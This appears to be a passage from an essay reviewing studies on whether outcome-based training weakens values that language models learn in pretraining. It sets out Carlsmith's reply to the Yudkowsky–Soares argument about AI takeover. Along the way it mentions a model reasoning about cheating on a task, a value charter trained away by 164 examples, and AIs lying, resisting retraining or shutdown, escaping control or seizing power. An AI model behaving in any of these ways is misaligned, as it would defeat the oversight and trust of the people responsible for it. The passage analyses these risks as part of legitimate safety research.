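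The experiments' most important limitation here is that the models learned a motive about fictional shipping crews from only 190 million tokens, whereas honesty and kindness run through trillions of tokens of human writing. Baines and colleagues also ran most versions only once, and they expect the leading companies to have better methods. Preferring the cheapest crew may also have been easier for the models to learn because ordinary text already contains so much about saving money. The experiments show that a motive can govern a model's behaviour when nothing opposes it and lose that influence after very little contrary training, but they can't show how much contrary training it would take to remove a value that pretraining had taught more deeply.

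Some measurements suggest that human traits weaken in general-purpose models. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared base and post-trained models with people in psychology experiments, and found that the post-trained models matched people less well, with a wider gap in newer generations.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen good traits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial behaviour. Across more than 50 other tests, the models outperformed a baseline with the same amount of computing on over 80%. Training only on health questions also reduced deception and cheating in other areas. This suggests that optimising for results does not always wear away human values. However, these rewards were for good conduct, and a company that wants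 an AI to outperform every human engineer will also need to reward it for engineering.

Together, the studies support the claim that optimising a language model for outcomes can weaken the human values it has learned, by an amount that depends on the reward and on how deeply the model learned each value. They don't support the claim that it removes those values entirely. None of the studies tests a model on problems where people can't tell a good choice from a bad one, so the values may still hold there, but this is untested.

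### Whether safety requires human-like values

This matters for safety only if an AI needs human-like values to be safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, doubts that it does. He was responding to an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training will produce AIs with alien drives, that the world such AIs would like best is worthless to people, and that superintelligent AIs will be able to create it.

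Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but uncertain. He notes that pretraining on human text gives AI systems ready-made concepts, such as goodness, that could shape their goals. Evolution lacked this advantage because early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. As a reason for doubt, he cites reasoning in which an OpenAI model considered whether to cheat on a task, amid strings of words that make little sense to people.

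Carlsmith mainly disagrees with the step from strange drives to disaster, which assumes that the AI will end up ruling the world and pursuing its favourite outcome without limit. A human with that much power would be dangerous too, so being human-like wouldn't be enough to make such a ruler safe. He wants developers to build an AI that follows instructions safely instead. It could refuse to do something terrible, but it wouldn't lie about refusing or resist retraining or shutdown.

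He compares such an AI with an image classifier. Researchers can construct pictures that make a classifier mistake a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do. The classifier is therefore alien in some sense, but still works well on most new pictures. Similarly, an AI's values could be imperfect in many situations without failing in the specific situations and way that would let it seize power.

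If he is right, the anchor could fail to extend in many respects without causing a catastrophe. Only something narrower than human values as a whole would have to extend, such as a firm refusal to deceive people or escape their control. Carlsmith thinks of this refusal as a limit on the AI's own actions, just as an honest person won't tell a lie even to prevent five lies later. He knows of no convincing argument that such a refusal must be exactly right to work.

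However, even a narrow refusal can be lost in training. The charter in the experiment by Baines and colleagues was also a set of limits on a model's choices, and 164 examples were enough to make the model mostly ignore it. A system that searches hard for ways to reach a long-term goal may also find actions that its refusals don't cover. Carlsmith, responding to this concern, agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how values generalise. He hopes that an AI that checks each action against its limits will be less vulnerable than one that tries to maximise something, but he treats this as an open question.

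Carlsmith also distinguishes an AI facing a new situation from an AI becoming more intelligent, two changes that people often discuss as one. If developers could test a system at a fixed level of ability and then give it more responsibility at that level, they would only have to predict how a familiar mind behaves in new circumstances. He compares this to getting to know a simulated human brain before giving it an important job. It would be reckless to give the brain an untested drug to make it smarter on the day it started. Developers can keep the two changes separate only if ability grows slowly enough to leave time for testing, and he agrees that a very rapid increase would be much more frightening.
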